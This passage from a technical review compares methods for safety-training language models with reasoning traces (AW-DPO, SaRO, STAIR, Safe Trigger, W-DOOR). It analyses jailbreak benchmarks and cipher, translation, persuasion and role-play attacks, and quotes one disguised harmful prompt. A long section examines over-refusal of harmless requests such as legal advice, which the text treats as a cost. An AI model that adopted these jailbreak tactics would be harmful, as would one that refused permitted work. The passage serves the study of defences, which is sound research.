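so the effect grows quickly as the two differences come closer to cancelling. This happens when one response has the better reasoning and the other has the better answer. The least reliable score thus has the most influence on pairs with mixed verdicts, where scoring the segments separately matters most.

Scoring each trace with several differently worded prompts and averaging the scores would reduce this noise. If the errors from different wordings are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that averaging over seven wordings would raise the reliability of the reasoning scores from 0.58 to about 0.9, similar to that of the answer scores. Averaging would not correct mistakes that the judge makes under every wording, and finding those would require people to score a sample of the traces.

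## What the weighted objective achieved in tests

Hu and colleagues tested AW-DPO on four openly released base models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. On SORRY-Bench, their main safety test, the final average attack success rate was below 1% for three of the models and 3.4% for Llama-2-7B. Much of that improvement came from other parts of the training. In the only experiment that compares AW-DPO with standard DPO on the same data, AW-DPO led to 94 fewer harmful responses across 9,240 prompts, and most of the difference seems to come from prompts written in a single cipher.

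### The training and test prompts

The preference pairs come from WildJailbreak, which *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced. Its developers took about 17,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations that had got a lightly safety-trained model to give harmful responses. GPT-4 identified about 105,000 tactics in these prompts, which fell into 5,688 distinct groups, including role play, fictional excuses and code names for harmful words. Language models then rewrote direct harmful requests, combining two to seven randomly chosen tactics in each. After filtering, the dataset had 82,728 disguised harmful prompts. One of them poses as a memory-recovery project and asks a "medical AI" to fill in a table of a patient's therapy sessions, supposedly with her consent.

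SORRY-Bench contains 440 plain requests and rewrites each one in six writing styles, with five persuasion techniques, in four encodings and in five other languages. Each rewrite usually changes only one thing about the request. The average ASR weights the plain set and the 20 rewritten sets equally, so one percentage point corresponds to about 92 prompts.

Some of these attacks were newer to the trained models than others. Role play appears in both datasets, and some WildJailbreak tactics resemble persuasion, such as giving a harmful request a noble purpose. Ciphers and translations are further from the training prompts. The underlying requests seem mostly separate. *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (2025) lists ten earlier datasets that supplied some of SORRY-Bench's requests, and the list doesn't include WildJailbreak or BeaverTails, the source of the refusal examples. SORRY-Bench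 therefore tests generalisation, but less for role play than for an unfamiliar cipher.

### Results after each stage of training

The table shows average ASR on SORRY-Bench and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. "Rationales" are the explanations GPT-4o wrote to precede each answer.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | Mistral-7B: ASR | Mistral-7B: MMLU |
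|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.02% | 38.71% | 41.35% | 42.21% |
| General instructions | 33.57% | 58.55% | 40.96% | 50.71% |
| General instructions with rationales | 16.38% | 58.68% | 25.24% | 54.95% |
| Refusal training | 9.22% | 60.50% | 30.23% | 48.32% |
| Refusals and general instructions with rationales | 5.42% | 58.93% | 6.57% | 55.39% |
| The same, then AW-DPO | 0.81% | 58.27% | 0.91% | 54.70% |

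Rationales helped even when the training data contained no dedicated safety examples. They halved Llama-3.1-8B's ASR, although the added text mostly explained why ordinary questions were safe to answer. Perhaps training a model to check whether requests are safe also helps it detect unsafe ones. The rationales could also have made the models worse at giving useful answers to harmful requests, which would lower the ASR without making the models more cautious.

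The stage that helped most differed between the two models. For Mistral, adding rationales to the refusal training data reduced the number of harmful responses from about 2,794 to 607, and AW-DPO reduced it to 84. Llama-3.1-8B already refused fairly well, so adding rationales only reduced its harmful responses from 852 to 501, and AW-DPO then reduced them to 75.

Some of these results are hard to reconcile with the benchmark's original findings. Xie and colleagues found that version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 67% of plain requests and 72% to 89% of those with persuasion added. Hu and colleagues tested version 0.3 and found nearly the same rate on plain requests, 66.6%, but only 15.3% with persuasion. Version 0.2 complied with about 9% of requests in Malayalam, while version 0.3 averaged 46% over the five languages. The rates for version 0.3 varied so little that no language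 could have been below about 34%.

The way responses were judged may explain the persuasion results. Xie and colleagues give their judge the original blunt request with the response, even when the model received a persuasive version. A judge given the persuasive version might accept the excuse in it and rate the answer as harmless. Hu and colleagues name GPT-4o as their safety judge but don't make clear whether it also scored the SORRY-Bench responses, or which version of the request it received. Comparisons between their own models are still informative if they judged them all the same way, but their averages shouldn't be compared with SORRY-Bench scores from other papers.

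If GPT-4o did score the test responses, AW-DPO had a further advantage over the fine-tuned models because it was trained on GPT-4o's scores. Any harmful text that GPT-4o tends to miss would then be neither penalised in training nor counted in the test.

### The effect of the weights

To isolate the effect of the weighted objective, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same preference data twice, once with standard DPO and once with AW-DPO. The average attack success rate was 1.83% with standard DPO and 0.81% with AW-DPO.

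| Type of prompt | Prompts | Harmful responses, standard DPO | Harmful responses, AW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 440 | 8 | 8 |
| Writing styles | 2,640 | 32 | 23 |
| Persuasion | 2,200 | 15 | 12 |
| Encodings | 1,760 | 76 | 2 |
| Other languages | 2,200 | 38 | 30 |
| All | 9,240 | 169 | 75 |

The methods tie on plain requests, and AW-DPO does better on every kind of disguise. But encoded prompts account for 74 of the 94 fewer harmful responses. For standard DPO, the ASR on encoded prompts was 4.32%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points across the four encodings. A spread that large means that the failures were very unevenly distributed. If $n_i$ is the number of harmful responses for encoding $i$, the reported figures imply

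$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} n_i = 76, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{4} n_i^2 \approx 4\,(19^2 + 28.6^2) \approx 4{,}716$$

where 19 is the average count and 28.6 is 6.5% of 440. These two sums fit only if about 68 of the 76 harmful responses came from one encoding. Without that encoding, the totals are about 101 for standard DPO and 75 for AW-DPO, out of 8,800 prompts.

After fine-tuning on rationales and before any preference training, Llama-3.1-8B gave 106 harmful responses to encoded prompts. By the same calculation, about 104 of these were in one encoding. The refusal-trained version gave only two in total. Fine-tuning on rationales may therefore have caused this weakness by teaching the model to work through one of the ciphers but not to refuse what it decoded. If the same encoding was responsible each time, standard DPO partly fixed the problem and AW-DPO fixed it almost completely.

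That is an improvement if the responses were truly harmful, but it may be specific to this model. On Llama-3.2-3B, AW-DPO increased the number of harmful responses to encoded prompts from 12 to 24. Hu and colleagues didn't run the same-data comparison on the other three models.

The remaining difference, 101 against 75, is about twice what chance would typically produce if every prompt were an independent test. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because many of the prompts are versions of the same request. Hu and colleagues also report no repeated training runs. The ± figures in their tables measure variation between kinds of rewording, not between models trained with different random seeds. A second run of standard DPO might have closed the gap on the cipher or opened a new one elsewhere.

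The learning rate could also explain a difference of this size. On Llama-3.2-3B, AW-DPO's ASR was 1.85% at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and 0.58% at $10^{-6}$. Doubling the rate cut harmful responses by about two-thirds, a larger relative effect than the change from standard DPO to AW-DPO on Llama-3.1-8B. Hu and colleagues don't say whether they tuned the rate for standard DPO. AW-DPO keeps training a segment that standard DPO neglects once the total margin is large, so it may just train the model more strongly. Standard DPO with a higher rate or more training might do as well.

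The higher rate for Llama-3.2-3B seems to have been chosen because it gave the best results on SORRY-Bench, the same benchmark used for the final score. Choosing settings on the test itself tends to make a method look better than it would on new prompts.

AW-DPO is meant to correct responses whose reasoning and answer don't match, which made up about 15% of the failures after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues don't report how common these mismatches were after standard DPO and after AW-DPO. A larger drop in mismatches with AW-DPO would support their explanation much more directly than a lower overall ASR.

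Hu and colleagues' paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The version with appendices answers a question, apparently from a reviewer, about whether the judge's scores were robust to rewording. No other group appears to have replicated the comparison with standard DPO.

### Preference training without reasoning

The main results also include a method labelled "+DPO", which the appendix describes as a baseline without reasoning, made by refusal training followed by DPO on preference pairs from BeaverTails. Because it is listed after fine-tuning on rationales, a reader could easily mistake it for standard DPO applied to the reasoning model.

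The results are consistent with the appendix. On Llama-3.1-8B, this baseline had an attack success rate of 1.00%, while standard DPO on the reasoning data had 1.83%, so they can't be the same model. Hu and colleagues also describe the baseline's effect on Mistral's general knowledge as a change from 48.32%, the refusal-trained model's score.

This matters because the baseline did well. The table compares how many harmful responses the baseline and AW-DPO gave, both across all 9,240 prompts and on the 2,200 in other languages.

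| Model | Refusal training and DPO: all | Refusal training and DPO: other languages | AW-DPO: all | AW-DPO: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 842 | 581 | 315 | 91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96 | 27 | 54 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 40 | 75 | 30 |
| Mistral-7B | 349 | 294 | 84 | 37 |

Llama-3.1-8B trained with ordinary refusals and standard DPO came within 17 harmful responses of AW-DPO and gave 77 fewer than standard DPO with reasoning. A model can therefore be very robust on SORRY-Bench without having learned to write out any safety reasoning. Reasoning didn't necessarily make the model less safe, though, because the two standard DPO versions used different preference data.

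AW-DPO has a much larger lead on Llama-2 and Mistral, but almost all of it is in other languages. In the rest of the benchmark, Mistral gave 55 harmful responses with refusal training and DPO, and 47 with AW-DPO. Llama-2 gave 261 and 224, though the version without reasoning did slightly better on plain requests and persuasion.

The segment weights probably contributed little to the lead in other languages. Before any preference training, fine-tuning on rationales had cut the ASR in those languages from 53% to 8% for Mistral and from 50% to 8% for Llama-2. The model may restate a non-English request in English while reasoning about it, and then treat it much like a request made in English. If so, the benefit comes from writing the reasoning trace, and any method that trains the model to write one should provide it. Reading the traces for Tamil or Marathi prompts would be an easy way to check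 this.

### Other attacks and borrowed preference pairs

Hu and colleagues also tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against three attacks that are not part of SORRY-Bench. AW-DPO reduced the success rate of PAP, a set of persuasive rewrites of harmful requests, from 25% to 1.25%. For an adaptive attack, which adjusts its prompts to the target model, the average harmfulness score fell from 5.17 to 1.75. The success rate of GPTFuzz, an automated method that generates jailbreak prompts, stayed at 5%.

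The PAP result is encouraging and partly addresses the concern about the persuasion scores on SORRY-Bench. But Hu and colleagues don't say how many prompts they used or what training the comparison model had received. If that model had not been trained on safety reasoning, the gain could come from fine-tuning on rationales rather than from AW-DPO. The test also doesn't compare AW-DPO with standard DPO.

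Building preference pairs is the slowest part of AW-DPO, so Hu and colleagues also tested whether one model's pairs could train another. They built one set with Llama-2-7B and used it to train the other three models.

| Model | ASR before preference training | ASR with borrowed pairs | ASR with its own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.60% | 1.85% | 0.58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.42% | 1.69% | 0.81% |
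| Mistral-7B | 6.57% | 3.05% | 0.91% |

The paper calls the loss in performance slight, but the models gave two to three times as many harmful responses when trained on borrowed preference pairs as when trained on their own. Borrowed pairs still removed more than half of the failures that remained after fine-tuning, so they would be useful when scoring new responses is too expensive.

For Llama-3.2-3B, the learning rate might explain the loss. With borrowed pairs, the model had an ASR of 1.85% and an MMLU score of 50.66%, almost the same as with its own pairs at the lower learning rate (1.85% and 50.68%). Hu and colleagues don't state which rate they used for the borrowed pairs. If it was the lower one, Llama-2's pairs worked just as well as the model's own.

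### Comparisons with other safety methods

Comparisons between methods are most useful when the methods start from the same model. Several competing methods start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so Hu and colleagues also applied their full procedure to that model.

| Method, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ASR | ASR in other languages | MMLU |
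|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.24% | 21.41% | 63.27% |
| Representation rerouting | 4.55% | 7.45% | 61.84% |
| STAIR | 3.09% | 3.68% | 70.38% |
| Rationales and AW-DPO | 2.92% | 9.05% | 65.29% |
| STAIR with three rounds of DPO | 1.33% | 2.09% | 71.34% |

STAIR, which trains models on step-by-step safety reasoning found by a search, is the strongest competing method. With three rounds of DPO, it beat AW-DPO on both safety and general knowledge. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their single round of fine-tuning and DPO takes much less compute. That is plausible, but they don't report training times or compute for the two methods.

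The difference in safety comes from other languages, since across the rest of the benchmark AW-DPO gave 71 harmful responses and STAIR with three rounds gave 77. When AW-DPO training started from the Llama-3.1-8B base model instead of the instruction-tuned one, the ASR was 0.81%, lower than any in this table, but the MMLU score was also lower, at 58.27%.

Representation rerouting, which involves no written reasoning, did worse than AW-DPO in these tests, but in Wang and colleagues' experiments it resisted persuasion better than their method of training on safety reasoning. The two sets of experiments used different reasoning methods, attacks and judges, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Together they suggest that the ranking depends heavily on the test.

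SafeChain, which fine-tunes models on reasoning traces for WildJailbreak prompts, had an ASR of 25.80% on the Llama-3.1-8B base model. Its developers had a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model write five responses to each prompt and discarded the prompt if any response was unsafe, which removed the prompts that the teacher found hardest. AW-DPO does nearly the opposite, learning from prompts to which the model gives both safe and harmful responses. However, SafeChain also lacks preference training, so its higher ASR can't be attributed to prompt selection alone.

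AW-DPO also gave lower average ASRs than the official chat versions of all four models. The difference was small for Llama-2 (3.41% against 5.51%) and large for Mistral (0.91% against 34.45%). But the chat versions are general assistants, and their higher ASRs can partly reflect their developers' decisions to have them answer more SORRY-Bench requests.

### General reasoning models

Models trained to reason about mathematics and science might already be safe if better reasoning makes refusals safer. Hu and colleagues tested four such models without further training.

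| Model | Average ASR | ASR on plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 47.20% | 75.00% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 46.02% | 67.50% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 9.31% | 8.41% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 5.26% | 4.55% |

Microsoft's two Phi-4 models gave harmful responses more often than the untrained Llama and Mistral base models. Hu and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning ability doesn't guarantee refusals. A model can also reason well about how to carry out a harmful request.

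But the Qwen models also reason before they answer, and their ASRs are far lower. The larger one even had a lower ASR than Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on rationales for ordinary questions (16.38%). These models differ in size, base model and safety training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A better test would use the same safety data to train two versions of one model, one from before general reasoning training and one from after.

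The results also may not hold for much stronger models, because Hu and colleagues trained only models of at most 8 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. A much stronger model might already match its answers to its reasoning more reliably, leaving fewer mismatches for AW-DPO to correct. It might also read ciphers that small models can't, which would make encoded attacks a more serious test.

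### Effects on general knowledge

AW-DPO usually had little effect on MMLU accuracy. Compared with the same model fine-tuned on rationales, accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points for Llama-2 and fell by 0.7 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral. Llama-3.2-3B lost 3.1 points. At the lower learning rate it would have lost only 0.9, but its ASR would have been 1.85% instead of 0.58%, so the last gains in safety did reduce accuracy. In the same-data comparison, AW-DPO scored 58.27% and standard DPO 57.66%, a difference too small to mean much from one run of each.

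These MMLU scores depend on more than knowledge. The Llama-2 base model scored 17.8%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. The scoring presumably counts answers in the wrong format as mistakes, so training can raise a score by teaching the model the expected format. MMLU also can't detect damage to other abilities, such as writing or programming.

Hu and colleagues say that DPO can reduce general ability, citing Mistral's fall from 48.32% to 41.45% with refusal training and DPO. The second figure is doubtful because their table gives the same accuracy and the same standard deviation, 12.55%, for Llama-2 with this training. Two models are very unlikely to match on both, so one entry is probably a copying error. A score of 41.45% would be a modest drop for Llama-2, whose refusal-trained version scored 43.77%. The same training lowered the accuracy of the two Llama-3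 models by only 1.4 and 2.5 points. Without the Mistral figure, there is little evidence that ordinary DPO causes a large loss.

A similar duplication affects the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's score after fine-tuning on rationales, 59.41% with a standard deviation of 14.03%, matches the result for the Llama-3.1-8B base model trained on borrowed pairs. The rise from 59.41% to 65.29% during AW-DPO is therefore also uncertain.

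### Over-refusal

Hu and colleagues did not measure how often their models refuse harmless requests. This omission is serious when ASR is very low, because some SORRY-Bench categories cover requests that many developers want their models to answer, including medical, legal and financial advice, advice on adult topics, and promotion of ethical beliefs such as vegetarianism. Xie and colleagues found that most of the 56 models they tested were willing to give legal advice. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the plain requests overall, partly because OpenAI's published rules allowed it to discuss adult topics.

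Llama-3.1-8B with AW-DPO complied with only eight of the 440 plain requests. Fifty of the requests are for advice classed in the benchmark as potentially unqualified, on medicine, finance, law, governance and dangerous machinery. Even if all eight harmful responses were to these requests, the model failed to help with at least 42 of them. Its training encouraged this, since GPT-4o's scoring policy lists unlicensed medical, legal and financial advice as disallowed.

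Refusing to give legal advice may be right for some uses, such as a bank's customer-service model, but the benchmark counts every such refusal as a success. *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* suggests that developers can set aside categories they consider permissible, such as legal advice. Reporting the ASR separately for crimes, hate speech and advice would show how much of AW-DPO's improvement comes from requests that almost everyone wants a model to refuse.

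The choice of training prompts adds to the concern, because the preference pairs include none of WildJailbreak's 78,706 harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports a test of a similar choice in supervised fine-tuning. Its researchers trained versions of Llama-2-7B on 300,000 general examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak, then measured refusals of 250 harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

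| WildJailbreak examples in training | Refusals of harmless jailbreak-like prompts | Refusals of plainly worded harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| Disguised harmful prompts only | 54.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts, plain and disguised | 1.6% | 8.8% |

Training on disguised harmful prompts alone made the model refuse more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled them. It had apparently learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak instead of the harm in it, a shortcut that safety reasoning is supposed to prevent. Adding harmless prompts to the training data almost eliminated these refusals.

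AW-DPO might avoid this. Before preference training begins, its models learn to explain why ordinary questions are safe, and the chosen responses contain both an assessment of the request and a refusal. But the verdict is the same in all of those assessments, so the model could learn to call any elaborate story harmful. Its written reasoning would then look careful even though it depended only on the request's style.

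A standard over-refusal test might not detect the problem. The plainly worded prompts in the last column come from XSTest, a set of harmless questions containing alarming words. The model that refused 54.8% of the jailbreak-like prompts refused slightly fewer XSTest questions than the model with no WildJailbreak training. AW-DPO therefore needs testing on harmless prompts that resemble its training data, and the 250 in WildJailbreak's evaluation set would be a good start.

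## Other preference methods that look inside the response

AW-DPO splits the loss between the reasoning and the answer. Other methods apply the unchanged DPO loss to preference pairs that differ mainly in the reasoning, train on single reasoning steps, or weight single tokens. Some of these methods don't need a separate judge model.

### Reflecting earlier

In *SaRO*, Mou, Luo and colleagues (2025) begin much as Hu and colleagues do, by fine-tuning a base model on reasoning that GPT-4o wrote for about 10,500 harmful and ordinary requests. Given a complicated harmful request, the fine-tuned models still tended to reason towards a helpful answer without checking the request against a safety policy. Mou and colleagues call this check a reflection, and they use preference pairs to teach the model to make it sooner.

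The training data starts from 580 harmful questions in BeaverTails that had both safe and unsafe answers. GPT-4o wrote reasoning traces leading to the safe answers, and a version of Qwen2.5-72B without safety training wrote traces leading to the unsafe ones. This produced 2,188 ordinary preference pairs, in which the safe response is preferred to the unsafe one. GPT-4o then split the unsafe traces into steps and wrote a reflection at each step, after which the response ends in the safe answer. One unsafe trace therefore yields several corrected versions, which differ in how early the reflection flags the danger. These versions form another 11,598 pairs, in which the one with the earlier reflection is always preferred. The model trains first on the ordinary pairs and then on these, with some general helpfulness data mixed in.

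The loss is standard DPO on the trace and answer together. If the two versions in a pair share their opening steps word for word, the log-ratios for that text are equal and cancel in the margin, so the training signal begins where one version reflects and the other continues without reflecting.

However, both versions can end in the same refusal, and DPO lowers the probability of everything in the rejected response after the point where they diverge. This makes the refusal slightly less likely after a late reflection, when the model should still refuse. AW-DPO would avoid this, because two equally safe answers get the same harmfulness score, which makes the answer weight zero.

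The table compares the stages of training. The over-refusal figures are for harmless XSTest questions.

| Training | Llama-3-8B: ASR on WildJailbreak | Llama-3-8B: over-refusal | Qwen2-7B: ASR on WildJailbreak | Qwen2-7B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 39.82% | 14.57% | 32.20% | 9.57% |
| Refusal training, then DPO | 36.20% | 8.91% | 31.80% | 8.26% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning | 23.35% | 7.83% | 27.20% | 3.70% |
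| The same, then DPO on ordinary pairs | 17.35% | 6.74% | 20.80% | 4.35% |
| The same, then DPO on reflection pairs | 13.75% | 7.39% | 13.30% | 5.22% |

Preference training cut the attack success rate by about two-fifths for Llama and by half for Qwen, compared with fine-tuning alone. Over-refusal and MMLU accuracy changed little. But ordinary pairs account for more than half of Llama's improvement and nearly half of Qwen's. The final models also had an extra stage of training on over five times as many pairs, so the rest of the gain may not come from ranking early reflections above late ones. Training on the same traces with the preference order randomised would test this.

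Mou and colleagues also had GPT-4o look for reflections in the traces for 200 WildJailbreak prompts. It found them in 122 of Llama's traces after fine-tuning, 175 after DPO on ordinary pairs and 194 at the end of training. Most of the increase again came from the ordinary pairs. These counts don't measure how early the reflections occur, which is what the second set of pairs is designed to change.

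The main drawback of SaRO is longer responses. On MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation, the SaRO version of Llama wrote 422 tokens per response, compared with 135 for refusal training followed by DPO. When Mou and colleagues fine-tuned on the shortest of five sampled traces, the length fell to 232 tokens, but the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 13.75% to 18.65%.

The safety classifier used to evaluate SaRO models checks only the final answer, so a harmful reasoning trace followed by a refusal counts as safe. Hu and colleagues would call that response jailbroken.

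### Searching for better steps

SaRO ranks a trace by when reflection first appears in it, regardless of the quality of the other steps. In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare the steps themselves. They first fine-tune an instruction-tuned model on nearly 20,000 traces from GPT-4o, with each step tagged. After that, the model generates and grades its own training data.

It does this with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique familiar from game-playing programs, which estimate how good a move is by playing the game out many times. Here, a move is one reasoning step and the end of the game is a final answer. Starting from the prompt, the search repeatedly chooses the step with the highest value of

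$$v + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}, \qquad c = 1.5$$

where $v$ is the step's estimated value, $n$ is the number of times the search has visited it, and $N$ is the number of visits to the step before it. The second term favours steps that the search has rarely tried. On reaching the end of a path it has already explored, the model writes four possible next steps, picks one at random and completes the response from there.

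The model then rates its own final answer for helpfulness, $H$, and safety, $S$, both scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The reward is

$$R = S \cdot H + 2S = S\,(H + 2)$$

Because $H + 2$ is at least 1, the reward has the same sign as $S$, so every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one. Greater helpfulness raises the reward for a safe answer and lowers it for an unsafe one. In practice the model labels answers only as safe or unsafe, so $S$ is 1 or −1. A curt refusal rated as completely unhelpful gets 1, a safe and fully helpful answer gets 3, and complete instructions for a crime get −3.

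The search passes this reward back to every step on the path. If nine of ten completions from one step are curt refusals and the tenth gives complete instructions, the step's average reward is 0.6. If another step at the same point leads to five of each, its average is −1. The two steps form a preference pair if the difference is large enough and the better step's value is high enough.

With $s$ for the shared earlier steps, $z^+$ for the better next step and $z^-$ for the worse one, the loss is

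$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z^+ \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^+ \mid x, s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z^- \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^- \mid x, s)}\right)$$

This avoids the theoretical problem with AW-DPO's answer margin, because steps that start from the same point have the same starting value, which cancels. The ideal margin is then the difference between the expected rewards after each step, which the search roughly estimates.

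A reasoning step gets its value from the answers that follow it. The model never grades the step's text, so a bad argument that happens to lead to refusals still counts as a good step.

Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds of search and training. They measured resistance to two kinds of jailbreak with StrongREJECT, a benchmark scored here so that 1 is completely safe. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 0.41 to 0.65 after fine-tuning, then to 0.70, 0.80 and 0.88 after the three rounds. General ability didn't decline. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 85.6% to 87.6%, and the model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, rose from 25.6% to 38.7%.

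Over-refusal is harder to assess because Zhang and colleagues used only the harmful half of XSTest, which can't detect it. STAIR's falling scores on InfoFlow, a test of judgement about privacy, are an indirect warning sign, because Zhang and colleagues attributed another method's poor score on it to refusals of harmless questions. STAIR's score fell from 0.80 to 0.74 between the first and third rounds for Llama, and from 0.86 to 0.76 in the last round for Qwen2-7B. Both models still finished above their starting scores.

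Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of comparing steps by training the model on the same number of pairs of complete responses from the same search trees. It scored 0.67 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.70 for step-level pairs. Repeating the search made a bigger difference, as a model trained on data from all the prompts in a single round scored 0.73, compared with 0.88 after three rounds. AW-DPO's advantage over standard DPO on the same data was also small outside one cipher, so assigning credit to smaller parts of a response seems to help less than better training data.

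Producing that data takes a lot of computation. With a search budget of 200 per prompt and about 10,000 prompts per round, three rounds require roughly six million completions, and the model also has to rate each one. AW-DPO needs only five responses per prompt. This supports Hu and colleagues' argument that AW-DPO requires much less computation than STAIR, though it relies on GPT-4o to score the responses.

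### A safety check after the reasoning

A model can sometimes detect the danger in its own response before it reaches the answer. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, collected harmful requests that two reasoning models had answered unsafely. They gave each request and its reasoning trace back to the model that had produced the trace, and asked it whether the trace had considered safety adequately.

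The 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 identified the risk in 82% of its failures on AdvBench, 70% on HEx-PHI (another set of harmful instructions) and 88% on XSTest. On WildJailbreak, where the requests are disguised, it identified the risk in only 45%. Miao and colleagues call this ability latent safety awareness and propose that training can make the model use it.

Qwen3-8B identified 60% of its failures on AdvBench and 100% on XSTest, but these results are less informative because it had failed on only about ten AdvBench prompts and one XSTest prompt. Miao and colleagues also say that the identification rate was consistently higher than the attack success rate, but it was lower for the DeepSeek model on WildJailbreak (44.79% against 49.90%). The comparison means little in any case, because the identification rate is a share of failures, while the attack success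 rate is a share of all prompts.

The test also lacks a control with harmless requests. A model asked to look for safety problems might find them everywhere, so finding many problems doesn't show that it can tell dangerous requests from safe ones. The test also has no version that shows the model only the request, so it is unclear whether rereading its own reasoning helps. Still, the result fits Wang and colleagues' finding that models that fail on a jailbreak can often produce a safe answer if sampled repeatedly.

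Safe Trigger, the resulting method, teaches the model to insert a tagged safety check between the reasoning and the answer. There, the model assesses the central request, checks whether its reasoning accounted for the risk, and writes guidance for the answer. The fine-tuning data has 10,000 examples each of general, harmful and jailbreak requests. Each harmful or jailbreak example keeps the model's original reasoning trace and adds a safety check and a new answer, both written by the same model. General examples have no check, so the model learns to use it selectively.

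For the DPO stage, the model writes four responses to each of 20,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak. Four yes-or-no indicators, each 1 or 0, describe a response. $F$ records whether the final answer is safe, $E$ whether the check is present, $T$ whether the trace considers safety sufficiently, and $K$ whether the analysis in the check is comprehensive. The paper doesn't name the model that sets them. The reward is

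$$R = F E\,(T + K + w_a) + F(1 - E)\,w_b + (1 - F)E\,w_c$$

with $w_a > w_b > w_c$. This produces the following ranking, from best to worst.

| Final answer | Safety check | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Present | $w_a$, plus up to 2 for the quality of the trace and the check |
| Safe | Absent | $w_b$ |
| Unsafe | Present | $w_c$ |
| Unsafe | Absent | 0 |

The last two rows are in the intended order only if $w_c$ is also positive, a condition Miao and colleagues do not state.

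The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the four responses become a preference pair if their rewards differ by at least a threshold $\delta$. Ordinary DPO then trains on the complete responses. The reward scores the parts separately, but only to choose the pairs, so the loss can still penalise sound reasoning that comes before a harmful answer. The reward also does not depend on the quality of the reasoning when the answer is unsafe.

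This way of choosing pairs can select a harmful response as the better one. If all four answers are unsafe and only some responses contain the check, a response with the check is preferred. A threshold above $w_c$ would exclude such pairs.

Safe Trigger reduced Qwen3-8B's attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak from 42.80% to 23.20%. The benefit of the DPO stage varied widely between models. For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, fine-tuning reduced the ASR from 49.90% to 29.95%, and DPO reduced it further to 17.75%. For Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning reduced it from 35.40% to 27.15%, but DPO barely changed it, to 27.10%. Training and test requests both came from WildJailbreak, so these results are weak evidence of how the method handles unfamiliar kinds of attack. Miao and colleagues also tested persuasive rewrites, where Qwen3-8B's ASR fell from 12% to 4%.

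The side effects look small. Across four models, average performance on three general benchmarks fell from 0.765 to 0.764, and over-refusal on XSTest rose from 3.5% to 3.6%. But XSTest did not detect the over-refusal in the earlier WildJailbreak experiment. Safe Trigger's DPO stage also uses only disguised harmful requests, so it too needs testing on harmless prompts written like jailbreaks.

### Learning to refuse and unlearning harm

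Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that the DPO loss is poorly suited to safety. Their method, W-DOOR, separates learning to refuse from unlearning harmful responses and gives some tokens in a refusal more weight than others. It does not use reasoning traces.

Their first objection is that DPO can stop too early when it teaches a model to refuse. DPO scales the gradient on both responses by $\sigma(-\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l))$, where $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in log-probability of the chosen response (the refusal) and the rejected one (the harmful response). If $\beta$ is 0.1, the harmful response's log-probability has fallen by 50, and the refusal's hasn't changed, the factor is 0.007, about 1% of its starting value. The model has almost stopped learning from this pair, even though the refusal is no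 more likely than before.

They also argue that DPO doesn't control what happens to responses outside the pair, some of which could also be harmful. Razin and colleagues' experiments on likelihood displacement show that the concern is realistic.

The basic method, DOOR, replaces the DPO loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, y_{l,<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma(-\beta \Delta_l)$$

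The first term trains the model to refuse when the opening of a harmful answer, $y_{l,<k}$, has been added to the prompt. This teaches it to refuse even after it has begun to comply, much as Qi and colleagues' training did. The second term, negative preference optimisation, makes the complete harmful response less likely.

Leaving out the added opening, a training step moves the model in the direction

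$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;-\; 2\,\sigma(\beta \Delta_l)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

At the start, both pushes have a factor of 1. In the example above, the factor on the harmful response falls to 0.013, while the factor on the refusal stays at 1. The model therefore keeps learning to refuse after it has unlearned that harmful response. Directly raising the refusal's probability also takes probability away from all other responses, including those outside the pair.

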